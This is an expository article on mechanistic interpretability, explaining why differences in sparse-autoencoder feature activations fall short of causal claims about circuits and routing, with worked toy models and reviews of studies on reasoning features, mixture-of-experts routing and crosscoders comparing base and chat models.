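# From feature activation differences to causal claims about model mechanisms

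## What an activation difference shows and what a causal claim adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, especially the language models behind AI chatbots. Researchers look for features, which are internal parts of a model that correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a plural subject, and try to use them to explain the model's behaviour. They often find that some features are active on French and others on English, or some on worked reasoning and others on plain description. Such a difference does not by itself show that the model has a separate circuit for each kind of input, or that something inside it routes the inputs along different paths.

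The difference in activity is an observation about a model running without intervention. A claim about circuits or routing is causal. It implies that damaging one part of the model would impair its French but not its English, or that changing some internal state would route French text through the English circuit. The observed difference can be real even if all such implications are false.

### The parts of a language model

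Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At the end it gives every possible next token a score. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the lists as a *residual stream* through which the layers pass information to one another. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream may have a few hundred dimensions per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

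A layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part contains several *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's position to another's. Each head computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies, because different matrices determine the two. An *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's numbers by a matrix, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's size. The intermediate results are the *neurons*, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

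A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features* as units of explanation instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model whose activity they take to represent some property of the input or output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring that a feature's activity also be causally relevant to the concept. The looser definition has the advantage of leaving causal relevance to be tested by experiment.

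The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An SAE is a small separate network. It takes a vector x of activations from the model and, apart from a constant term, rewrites it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the d's are fixed directions, together called the dictionary, and the z's are the strengths of the features on this particular input. The dictionary has many more directions than x has dimensions, and training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x accurately with very few nonzero z's. Nothing in that training objective concerns what the rest of the model does with x.

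A *transcoder* is a similar dictionary that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, so it represents the layer's computation more directly. Tracing a computation through MLP layers in detail is hard with SAE features, because each feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by using transcoders to link features from layer to layer. Features can also be plain MLP neurons, with no trained dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

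Some activation differences may come from the dictionary's training rather than from the model. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained with the same architecture and data but different random initializations often share fewer than half of their features. They also describe *absorption*, in which a feature can be inactive even though the information it tracks is present. For example, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of the broader feature's direction.

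### Circuits, separate circuits and routing

An *activation difference* between two conditions is a measured difference in which features fire, how often, or how strongly. A simple measure is *intersection over union*, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. If one condition activates 60 features, another activates 50, and 30 are active in both, the union has 80 features and the score is 30/80, or 0.375. Scores range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

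The causal terms concern *components*, meaning any parts of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as attention heads, layers, neurons or features. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections hypothesised to carry out a behaviour. Claiming *separate circuits* for two conditions means that they depend on different components, so damaging one set impairs the model's behaviour in one condition but not the other. Claiming *routing* means that a component, called a gate, selects which of several pathways processes the content but doesn't supply the content itself. Barez and colleagues use the word more loosely when they write that attention routes information. They mean that it moves information between token positions, which doesn't imply a choice between pathways.

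### Three designs with identical activations

A toy model makes the gap between the observation and the causal claim easy to see. It receives inputs of two kinds, P and Q, and has three features, a, b and c. On every P input the values of (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1). On every Q input they are (0, 1, 1). The output is always 2. The active features are a and c for P, and b and c for Q, which gives an intersection over union of 1/3. At least three wirings fit these facts:

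- **Design 1, shared.** One unit computes h = a + b, and the output is 2h.
- **Design 2, separate.** Two units compute h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and the output is 2h₁ + 2h₂.
- **Design 3, gated.** Two units each copy the content, u = v = c, and the output is 2(1 − b)u + 2bv. When b is 0 only u counts, and when b is 1 only v does.

On P inputs, the shared design gives h = 1, the separate design gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the gated design gives b = 0 and u = 1. All three output 2, and the same arithmetic holds for Q. Recording a, b, c and the output over a million inputs therefore gives identical data for every design. In *Position*, which applies the theory of causal inference to interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available interactions with the model cannot tell apart. To shrink the class, a researcher has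 to record other parts of the model or change something, because more recordings of the same kind will not rule out any of the explanations.

### A ladder of claims

Between the bare activation difference and a claim about routing lie several intermediate claims, each of which needs something that the one before it does not supply:

1. The feature correlates with the condition.
2. It predicts the condition on new data.
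3. Changing the feature changes the output.
4. The feature carries the effect in the model's natural mechanism, the computation it performs when nobody intervenes.
5. The two conditions use separate mechanisms.
6. A gate selects between those mechanisms.

**Correlation and prediction.** Correlation requires only a sample in which the feature is more active on P than on Q. In a large dictionary, some features will meet this condition by chance. If you test 16,000 features one at a time, at a threshold that chance passes once in a thousand, about sixteen will differ even if the two kinds of input are the same. Testing whether the difference predicts P on fresh examples removes these accidents, but does not by itself establish which property the feature tracks. If all the P texts are longer, a feature that responds to length will sort new texts just as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic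 Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a feature's description. Selected examples that activate the feature are weak evidence. Correct prediction on unseen positive and negative examples is stronger, and correct prediction on hard negatives, which resemble positive examples but lack the property, is stronger still.

In the toy model, feature a passes every test of this kind because it is 1 on all P inputs and 0 on all Q inputs, regardless of how the model is wired.

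Showing that a component or feature affects the output requires an intervention. Researchers can remove a component's contribution (ablation), raise or lower a feature's activation during a run (steering), or replace a component's activation with its value from another input (*activation patching*). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now produces "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

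A feature can sort the inputs without error and still have no effect on the output. In the toy model's gated design, removing feature a on a P input leaves the output at 2, because nothing there takes feature a as an input. In the shared and separate designs, the same removal lowers the output from 2 to 0.

A similar split appears in real models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 SAE features from each layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to get a list of associated words, then gave the feature two scores. The input score measures how closely the tokens that activate the feature match the list, and the output score measures how much raising the feature promotes words on the list. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network mostly had high input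 scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern reversed. One early feature activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Raising it moderately did nothing useful, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". A late feature associated with "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

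A feature with a low output score may still affect the model's output, because the score measures only how much the feature directly promotes particular words. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, perhaps because they provide input to later layers.

Interventions on SAE features have a further complication because an SAE rebuilds x only approximately. If a researcher deletes a feature and passes the rebuilt vector to the model, the model loses both the feature and the SAE's error, and either loss could explain a change in output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error by adding to the original x only the difference that the changed feature makes.

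Joshi and colleagues use refusal, when a model declines a harmful request, to show what a successful intervention can establish. If activations at some layer differ between refused and accepted requests, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that interventions at this layer change refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result is enough to say that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

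An edit can succeed through a route that the model does not otherwise use. Researchers often patch only one direction within a component's activation and leave the rest alone. Makelov and colleagues observed that such a patch can change the output only if the direction has different values on the two prompts and a change along it can affect later computation. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. One part differs between the prompts but has no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one.

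Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the argument with a numerical example. A model has three internal coordinates, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and output 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and output 0. Patching from A into B along the direction midway between the first two coordinates changes B's state to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, the same as A's. But in the unpatched model, the difference in output comes entirely from the third coordinate, which the patch did not change. Patching one coordinate at a time shows this, because the output stays at 0 when the first or second is patched and becomes 1 when the third is.

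The problem also occurs in real models. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of names in a sentence, although earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed little to the task. They found the direction by optimising for a patch that would change the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with patches of the whole state at the same place, and reports similar effects in unmodified models on natural tasks, mostly through attention. The edits are no larger than ordinary differences between states, so checking their size will not catch them. These results are a strong reason to distrust a patch whose direction was chosen for its effect. They are a weaker reason to distrust patching a whole component, which in the numerical example would leave the dormant coordinate at zero.

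An ablation without effect also does not prove that a component was doing nothing, because a model with a spare route can keep its answer when its usual route is removed. In the gated design, feature b selects the pathway on Q inputs, but the output is still 2 after b is removed because the content then passes through u. Claims about the natural mechanism therefore need some test of the alternative pathways and more than one kind of intervention, preferably using values that the component takes on ordinary inputs.

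**Separate mechanisms.** A single feature's role says nothing yet about how two conditions relate. For that a researcher has to damage each candidate mechanism and test both conditions each time. The results for the toy model are these:

| Intervention | Shared | Separate | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P 2, Q 2 | P 2, Q 2 | P 2, Q 2 |
| Remove h, h₁ or u | P 0, Q 0 | P 0, Q 2 | P 0, Q 2 |
| Remove h₂ or v | no such unit | P 2, Q 0 | P 2, Q 0 |
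| Remove a | P 0, Q 2 | P 0, Q 2 | P 2, Q 2 |
| Remove b | P 2, Q 0 | P 2, Q 0 | P 2, Q 2 |
| Set b = 1 and a = c = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Removing h harms performance on both kinds of input. Removing h₁ or u harms it only on P, and removing h₂ or v harms it only on Q. A claim of separate circuits needs this two-way pattern as evidence, but it also matters where in the model the pattern appears. In the shared design, removing a harms performance only on P and removing b harms it only on Q, even though a and b lead into the same circuit. A researcher who tested only a and b would report two circuits. Unless researchers specify which part of the computation their claim covers, evidence about a and b can be mistaken for evidence about the whole.

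Overlap scores do not settle the matter either, even when they count causally important parts instead of active features. Suppose we list every part whose removal harms P and every part whose removal harms Q. In the shared design, the lists are (a, h) and (b, h), which score 1/3. In the separate design, they are (a, h₁) and (b, h₂), which score 0. In the gated design, they are (c, u) and (c, v), which score 1/3. The score is therefore the same for the shared design, where one common unit performs the computation, and the gated design, where a common source of content feeds two pathways.

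Removing hidden units gives the same results in every row for the separate and gated designs. Unlike the other units, a gate supplies no content. The last row of the table tests for this by setting b to 1 while a and c are 0, so that b has nothing to select. This produces 2 in the separate design, where b is itself the content, and 0 in the gated design.

The state (0, 1, 0) never occurs on a P or Q input, so it is fair to object to relying on this test alone. Another test leaves the content in place. In the gated design, removing v on a Q input drops the output to 0. Setting b to 0 as well returns the output to 2, because the content then goes through u. The same two steps in the separate design, with h₂ in place of v, leave the output at 0. This recovery in the gated design is hard to explain unless b controls which pathway is in use. However, these experiments only distinguish among three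 designs specified in advance. In a real model, how many other designs remain consistent with the results depends on what one assumes about the possible wirings.

### Routing in the literal sense

Some language models are built with a gate. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces some or all of its MLP layers, each with a set of parallel networks called experts. A small component called the router multiplies the token's activation vector by a matrix to get one score per expert. The model runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. According to work cited in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), such models can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters on a given input. Researchers don't have to infer the routing, because they can inspect the list of selected experts.

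Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, handles a single domain such as medicine or mathematics. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning. The features of an expert with one domain should fall into a single cluster. At the layer they examined, each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. The experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but each serves many unrelated purposes. One expert may well perform different operations for different inputs, so two conditions could use the same expert without sharing a mechanism.

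Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute the selection of experts to how the model arranges its activations. Since the router is a linear map, tokens with similar activation vectors must get similar scores. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" in everyday text and in a coding context activated largely the same experts in the first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers, as context shaped the token's activations. In the deeper layers of some models, whole prompts on unrelated subjects activated nearly identical experts while the model was processing them. The experts unused at that stage still mattered once the model began to generate text. So even with a literal router, a difference in which experts run comes from a difference in activations. To show that two experts do different work, a researcher still has to remove one and see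 which inputs the model handles worse.

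## Features that fire on reasoning text

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, in which the model may check an earlier step (reflection) or give up on one approach and try another (backtracking). Several research groups have looked for SAE features that fire more on chains of thought than on direct answers, and called the ones they found "reasoning features".

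Reasoning text differs from other text in wording as well as in reasoning. Chains of thought contain a lot of "wait", "but" and "let me", so a feature that detects only the word "wait" would fire more on them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features found by comparing activations on the two kinds of text respond to the reasoning or to the words that usually come with it.

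### How contrastive selection works

*Contrastive selection* means ranking features by how differently they behave on two sets of text. Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 passages of reasoning with 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The reasoning came from either s1K-1.1, which pairs hard mathematics problems with solutions written by reasoning models, or General Inquiry, which covers a wider range of subjects. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. No passage was longer than 64 tokens.

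A feature has a separate activation at every token, so a passage gives up to 64 numbers per feature. Ma and colleagues kept only the largest, which is called max pooling:

aᵢ(x) = maxₜ fᵢ(x, t)

Here fᵢ(x, t) is the activation of feature i at token t of passage x. They then computed Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

dᵢ = (mean of aᵢ on reasoning − mean of aᵢ on ordinary text) / s

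The denominator s is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of a weighted average of the two sets' variances. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on ordinary text, and s is 2, then d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues ranked the features by d and kept the top 100 as candidates.

In the main experiments, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Even so, they detected reasoning text only modestly well. In one follow-up run, where the candidates' average d was 0.83, a typical candidate scored the reasoning passage higher in about 67 per cent of random pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

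The set-up may also have favoured features that detect particular words. Under max pooling, one "wait" can give a whole passage a high score, while a feature that is weakly active throughout scores low however long it stays active. A window of 64 tokens, two or three sentences, leaves little room for a line of reasoning to fail and be abandoned. Web text also differs from a chain of thought in subject, tone and grammatical person, so comparing the two introduces more confounds than comparing a chain of thought with direct answers to the same questions.

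The features selected also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning text. In the Gemma 3 models, the 100 candidates from the mathematics dataset and the 100 from General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32 features, an intersection over union of 0.06 to 0.19. If contrastive selection found features for reasoning in general, the two lists should overlap much more.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) also ranks features by the difference in their mean activation, but it does not claim that its features cause reasoning. One of its most discriminative features fires on words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", along with common function words.

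### Adding the words without the reasoning

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- **Specificity:** it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

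They tested the second criterion by *token injection*. For each candidate, they found the tokens and short sequences on which it was most active, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Their eight strategies included putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing other words with them, and inserting pairs or triples of adjacent tokens. They tried these strategies on 500 passages, measured the rise in activation with Cohen's d, and classified each feature by its largest effect. They called a feature "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 to 0.8, "weakly token-driven" from 0.2 to 0.5, and "context-dependent" below 0.2.

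The experiments covered 22 configurations: 14 main ones, six on additional models and two that repeated one configuration with other ranking measures. The table gives the percentage of candidates in any of the three token-driven classes and, in brackets, the percentage that showed a large effect.

| Model | Layer | Mathematics | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 79 (54) | 83 (47) |
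| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 45 (23) | 56 (33) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 75 (38) | 64 (29) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 90 (58) | 79 (46) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 90 (63) | 78 (47) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 89 (66) | 72 (39) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 77 (46) | 59 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 83 (37) | 67 (26) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 46 (8) | 43 (6) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 56 (2) | 43 (1) |

Ma and colleagues report that, in the main configurations, 45 to 90 per cent of candidates activate when a few tokens are injected. "Activate" is a generous word for the lower effect-size classes, because a d of 0.2 means that the average activation rose by a fifth of a standard deviation, which can happen if the feature responds strongly in a small share of passages. Large effects occur in 23 to 66 per cent of candidates in the main configurations and 1 to 8 per cent in the two Gemma 2 models.

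Taking the best of eight strategies also raises the figures, but not through chance. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so fewer than one feature in a hundred would reach 0.2 by chance, even with eight attempts. The result is best read as the features' sensitivity to the most effective insertion, which is very high for Gemma 3. At layer 22 of the 12B model, which had the fewest token-driven features of any Gemma 3 layer, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on real reasoning.

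### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature can pass the token-injection test and still detect only a turn of phrase. Ma and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examine the context-dependent features, or a sample of 20 if there were more. Gemini read passages that activated each feature and proposed a description of what the feature detects. It then wrote text that fitted the description but contained no reasoning, which counted as a false positive if the feature reached half of its maximum activation on reasoning. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

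Feature 13167 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, was active on passages in which a model planned its answer to a question about AI or search engines. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on the "I". The feature was strongly active on two other passages that began with that phrase, one about spotting a suitcase at an airport and one about coring an apple. It was inactive on a paraphrase that began, "The starting point is determining the main issue". The feature probably passed the injection test because the phrase is longer than the pairs and triples used in that test.

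In the main configurations, Gemini classified none of the 248 features it examined as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. It found none among the 126 features from the other configurations either. None of the Gemma 2 features qualified, even though they had barely responded to injected tokens.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one of Gemini's "non-reasoning" texts, a speaker works out whether a car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and comparing the tyres with it, which is simple practical reasoning. Some paraphrases replaced a model's planning with a plain statement of the conclusion, such as that bias in AI mostly enters during data collection, and a reasoning feature might correctly stay inactive on these. But the suitcase and apple examples are hard to explain away, and so are paraphrases that keep every step of a calculation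 but on which the feature still doesn't fire.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on the three top-ranked mathematics features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. They raised each feature by twice its maximum activation and tested the model on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME accuracy went from 26.7 per cent to 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent for the three features, and GPQA accuracy from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. The abstract calls these changes minimal, although the first feature lowered GPQA accuracy by 24 points. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's output in general. With only one steering strength and three features, the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning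 either way.

### Why a sparsity penalty might favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors. They write the model's activation on a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with strength a. The random vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, so each typically carries only b/√(k − 1).

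Suppose that the SAE's dictionary W already contains all k directions, at right angles to one another. Without a sparsity penalty, it could rebuild h perfectly. With one, it chooses the feature strengths z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the second term is λ times the sum of the strengths' absolute values. Because the directions are at right angles, each strength has its own solution: shrink the coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The other coordinates are individually small, so most of them vanish when k is large. The theorem states that the expected energy (the sum of squares) that survives from the varying part is at most

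b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This bound shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9 regardless of k. According to the exact expression in the proof, the varying part keeps 72 per cent of its energy if it spreads over 4 dimensions, 15 per cent over 100, and 0.04 per cent over 900. A second theorem covers SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. If such an SAE keeps 10 strengths and the variation spreads over 1,000 dimensions, the SAE captures at most about 17 per cent of the variation.

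Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of how SAEs train. A real SAE learns its dictionary, its directions are not at right angles, and it computes feature strengths in a single pass instead of solving a minimisation problem.

A more serious limitation is that the mathematics does not require v₁ to represent a word. If every instance of backtracking shared some component, regardless of wording, that component would also be a stable direction, and the penalty would preserve it just as well as "wait". The theorem's setup excludes such a component by assuming that g averages to zero and favours no direction. The theorem therefore describes the case where pieces of reasoning share nothing except their cues, and whether this is true of language models is the point in dispute.

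*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE recovers behaviour directions when each activation is a combination of a few sufficiently distinct directions plus a little noise. This conclusion is the opposite of the previous theorem's, but the two are compatible because the previous theorem assumes that reasoning is spread out rather than sparse.

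### Features that change reflection and strategy

Several groups have found that editing certain features changes how a model reasons. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from ten words that reasoning models use unusually often. They scored each feature in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by how much of its activation fell within a few tokens of those words, and favoured features that responded to several of them. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

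They steered the model with each of the 46 features on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, then tested the most promising ones further. One feature raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, but this is a gain of only four problems out of 30, and it is the best result among several features. The effect on length is more convincing, because another feature made the chains of thought 14 to 21 per cent longer on all three benchmarks.

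Zhang and colleagues trained an SAE on a smaller DeepSeek model, using only the activation at the end of each reasoning step. They used a language model to label steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and averaged the directions of the features most specific to reflection. When they added or removed this average direction, the number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 ranged from 58.6 to 166.9, compared with 90.5 without an edit. The direction came from mathematics problems but also worked on science and logic questions. They chose a different direction because it made the model more confident in its next token. This one cut reflection steps to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of one question out of 30. If this result holds on larger tests, much of this model's visible reflection contributes little to its answers.

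These edits clearly change behaviour, but they don't answer Ma and colleagues' objection, which is about what activates a feature. Steering shows only the effect of amplifying it. Amplifying a feature that only promotes the word "wait" would also change behaviour, because a model that has just written "wait" tends to go back and check its work.

The location of Zhang and colleagues' edit makes this explanation likely in their case. They changed the residual stream after the model's final layer, at the last token of each step. The only later computation that uses the stream at that point is the one that scores the next token, so the edit can affect the reasoning only by changing which word starts the next step. Their word counts fit this explanation. With the confidence direction, steps began less often with "Wait" and more often with numbers and other pieces of calculation.

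Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the keyword explanation in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They looked for features that promote words typical of five strategies, including backtracking and verifying a result by another method, and kept those best at inducing each strategy. They then compared steering with these features to raising the scores of the keywords. A panel of three language models judged whether the edited text showed the strategy more clearly than unedited text. Feature steering succeeded in 76 per cent of cases on AIME and 87 per cent on GPQA, against 41 and 49 per cent for keyword boosting. In one example, boosting the keywords made the model write "another value" and continue the same check, while steering with the feature made it propose a different approach.

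This rules out the simplest version of the keyword explanation, in which a short list of words accounts for the whole effect. But the main comparison again used the last layer, where a feature amounts to a pattern of score changes over the whole vocabulary. Such a pattern can promote a natural opening like "Alternatively, maybe I can" and suppress competing words, which boosting a handful of keywords cannot do. In one of the two models tested, features from layers 23 to 31 steered about as well, which is better evidence for a deeper mechanism because later layers process the edit.

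Fang and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by appending "wait" to a finished chain of thought and steering the continuation towards a strategy that a separately trained network had chosen. This corrected 33 per cent of the DeepSeek model's wrong answers on MATH-500, while "wait" alone corrected 21 per cent. The word accounts for a good part of the benefit, and the feature and the choice of strategy add to it.

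No study has applied both kinds of test to the same features. Ma and colleagues took candidate features from Galichin and colleagues' SAE and found that 59 to 77 per cent were token-driven to some degree. However, they chose those candidates by Cohen's d and did not test the 46 as a group. Fang and colleagues found that only about 30 per cent of the features selected by Galichin and colleagues' score can induce a reasoning strategy, compared with 52 to 61 per cent of those chosen for the words they promote. So activity near reasoning words is a poor way to choose features, even for steering.

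### Whether one feature could pass

Ma and colleagues' criteria are strict, and their procedure makes them even harder to meet. Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases per feature and needed to find only three that failed to activate it. If a feature stayed active on 90 per cent of paraphrases and failures were independent, the chance of at least three failures in 50 would still be about 89 per cent. The final verdict was a judgement based on all the evidence, so a few failures need not have been decisive. But Ma and colleagues report no test of the procedure on a feature whose meaning is uncontested, such as one for French text, so it is unclear how often a good feature would pass.

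Reasoning is also a very broad category. Logical deduction, planning and backtracking may have little in common inside a model, and a feature that tracked only one of them would look unreliable as a detector of reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that a model may represent reasoning across many features, or in features that combine a cue with something more. Their results count against labelling single features found through this kind of contrast as reasoning features, but they do not show that SAEs miss reasoning altogether.

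Alternatively, the usual dictionaries may work at the wrong scale. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* argues that features of individual tokens are a poor match for properties of whole reasoning steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested a similar idea on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They trained some SAEs on single tokens, as usual, and others on activations averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. In each dictionary, they looked for one feature for each of five narrower targets, such as backtracking, planning and causal mechanism. They fixed each feature's detection threshold in advance, then tested the feature on passages that kept the reasoning without the cue words and on passages that kept the cue words without the reasoning.

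The features from the token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5 per cent of the passages that backtracked without cue words. This supports Ma and colleagues' diagnosis with a different model and a different way of choosing features. The best feature from an SAE trained on averages detected 66 per cent of these passages, and it mostly stayed inactive when only the cue words remained.

A single feature can therefore fire on backtracking even when the wording changes, at least much of the time. It would probably still fail Ma and colleagues' procedure, because it did not fire on a third of the reworded passages. It also describes a whole stretch of text, so it cannot identify the token at which the model changed course. Wang and colleagues report that features from this SAE steer text towards their concepts better than token-level features do, but that score is an average over 1,000 features of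 all kinds. Testing whether the model relies on this particular feature when it backtracks would take a further experiment, such as removing the feature while the model works through problems on which it normally changes its approach.

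## Features that seem to exist in only one model

Researchers found the reasoning features in the previous section by running one model on two kinds of text. They can also run two models on the same text and compare their features. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text of every kind, then train it further to get a *chat model* that holds conversations and declines some requests. This further training, or *fine-tuning*, takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope its effects are limited enough to study one by one. A feature found in the chat model but not in the base model does not by itself show that fine-tuning built a new mechanism.

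### How a crosscoder assigns a feature to a model

A *crosscoder* is a sparse dictionary trained on both models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. For each token, it takes the two models' activations at the same layer, computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature, and uses those strengths to rebuild both activations. Apart from constant terms,

base ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + fₘbₘ

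chat ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₘcₘ

The vectors bⱼ and cⱼ are feature j's directions in the base and chat models. Because both models share the strengths, a feature can't fire in one and stay silent in the other. Only its directions can differ. If bⱼ has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the rebuilt base activation, and researchers assign it to the chat model. Their measure is

Δⱼ = ½ · [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)]

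where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. Δ is 1 if only the chat direction has any length, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 0 if only the base direction has any length.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They called a feature "chat-only" if Δ was at least 0.9, meaning its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. 3,176 features met this threshold.

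### False exclusivity

The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding to the reconstruction error a penalty proportional to the sum of fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) over all features. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model even when both models have it.

In *complete shrinkage*, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty deletes the weaker part. In a simplified case, the penalty reduces each part by λ/2, as in the previous section, and removes any part smaller than λ/2. Suppose λ is 0.2, the feature's strength is 1, and the concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model. The best chat direction then has length 0.9 and the best base direction has length 0, so Δ is 1. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

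In *latent decoupling* ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature), the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models as two features, each exclusive to one model. For a concept with strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model, a single shared feature incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with strength 3, together incur the same penalty, 3 + 3 = 6. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does not favour the shared feature.

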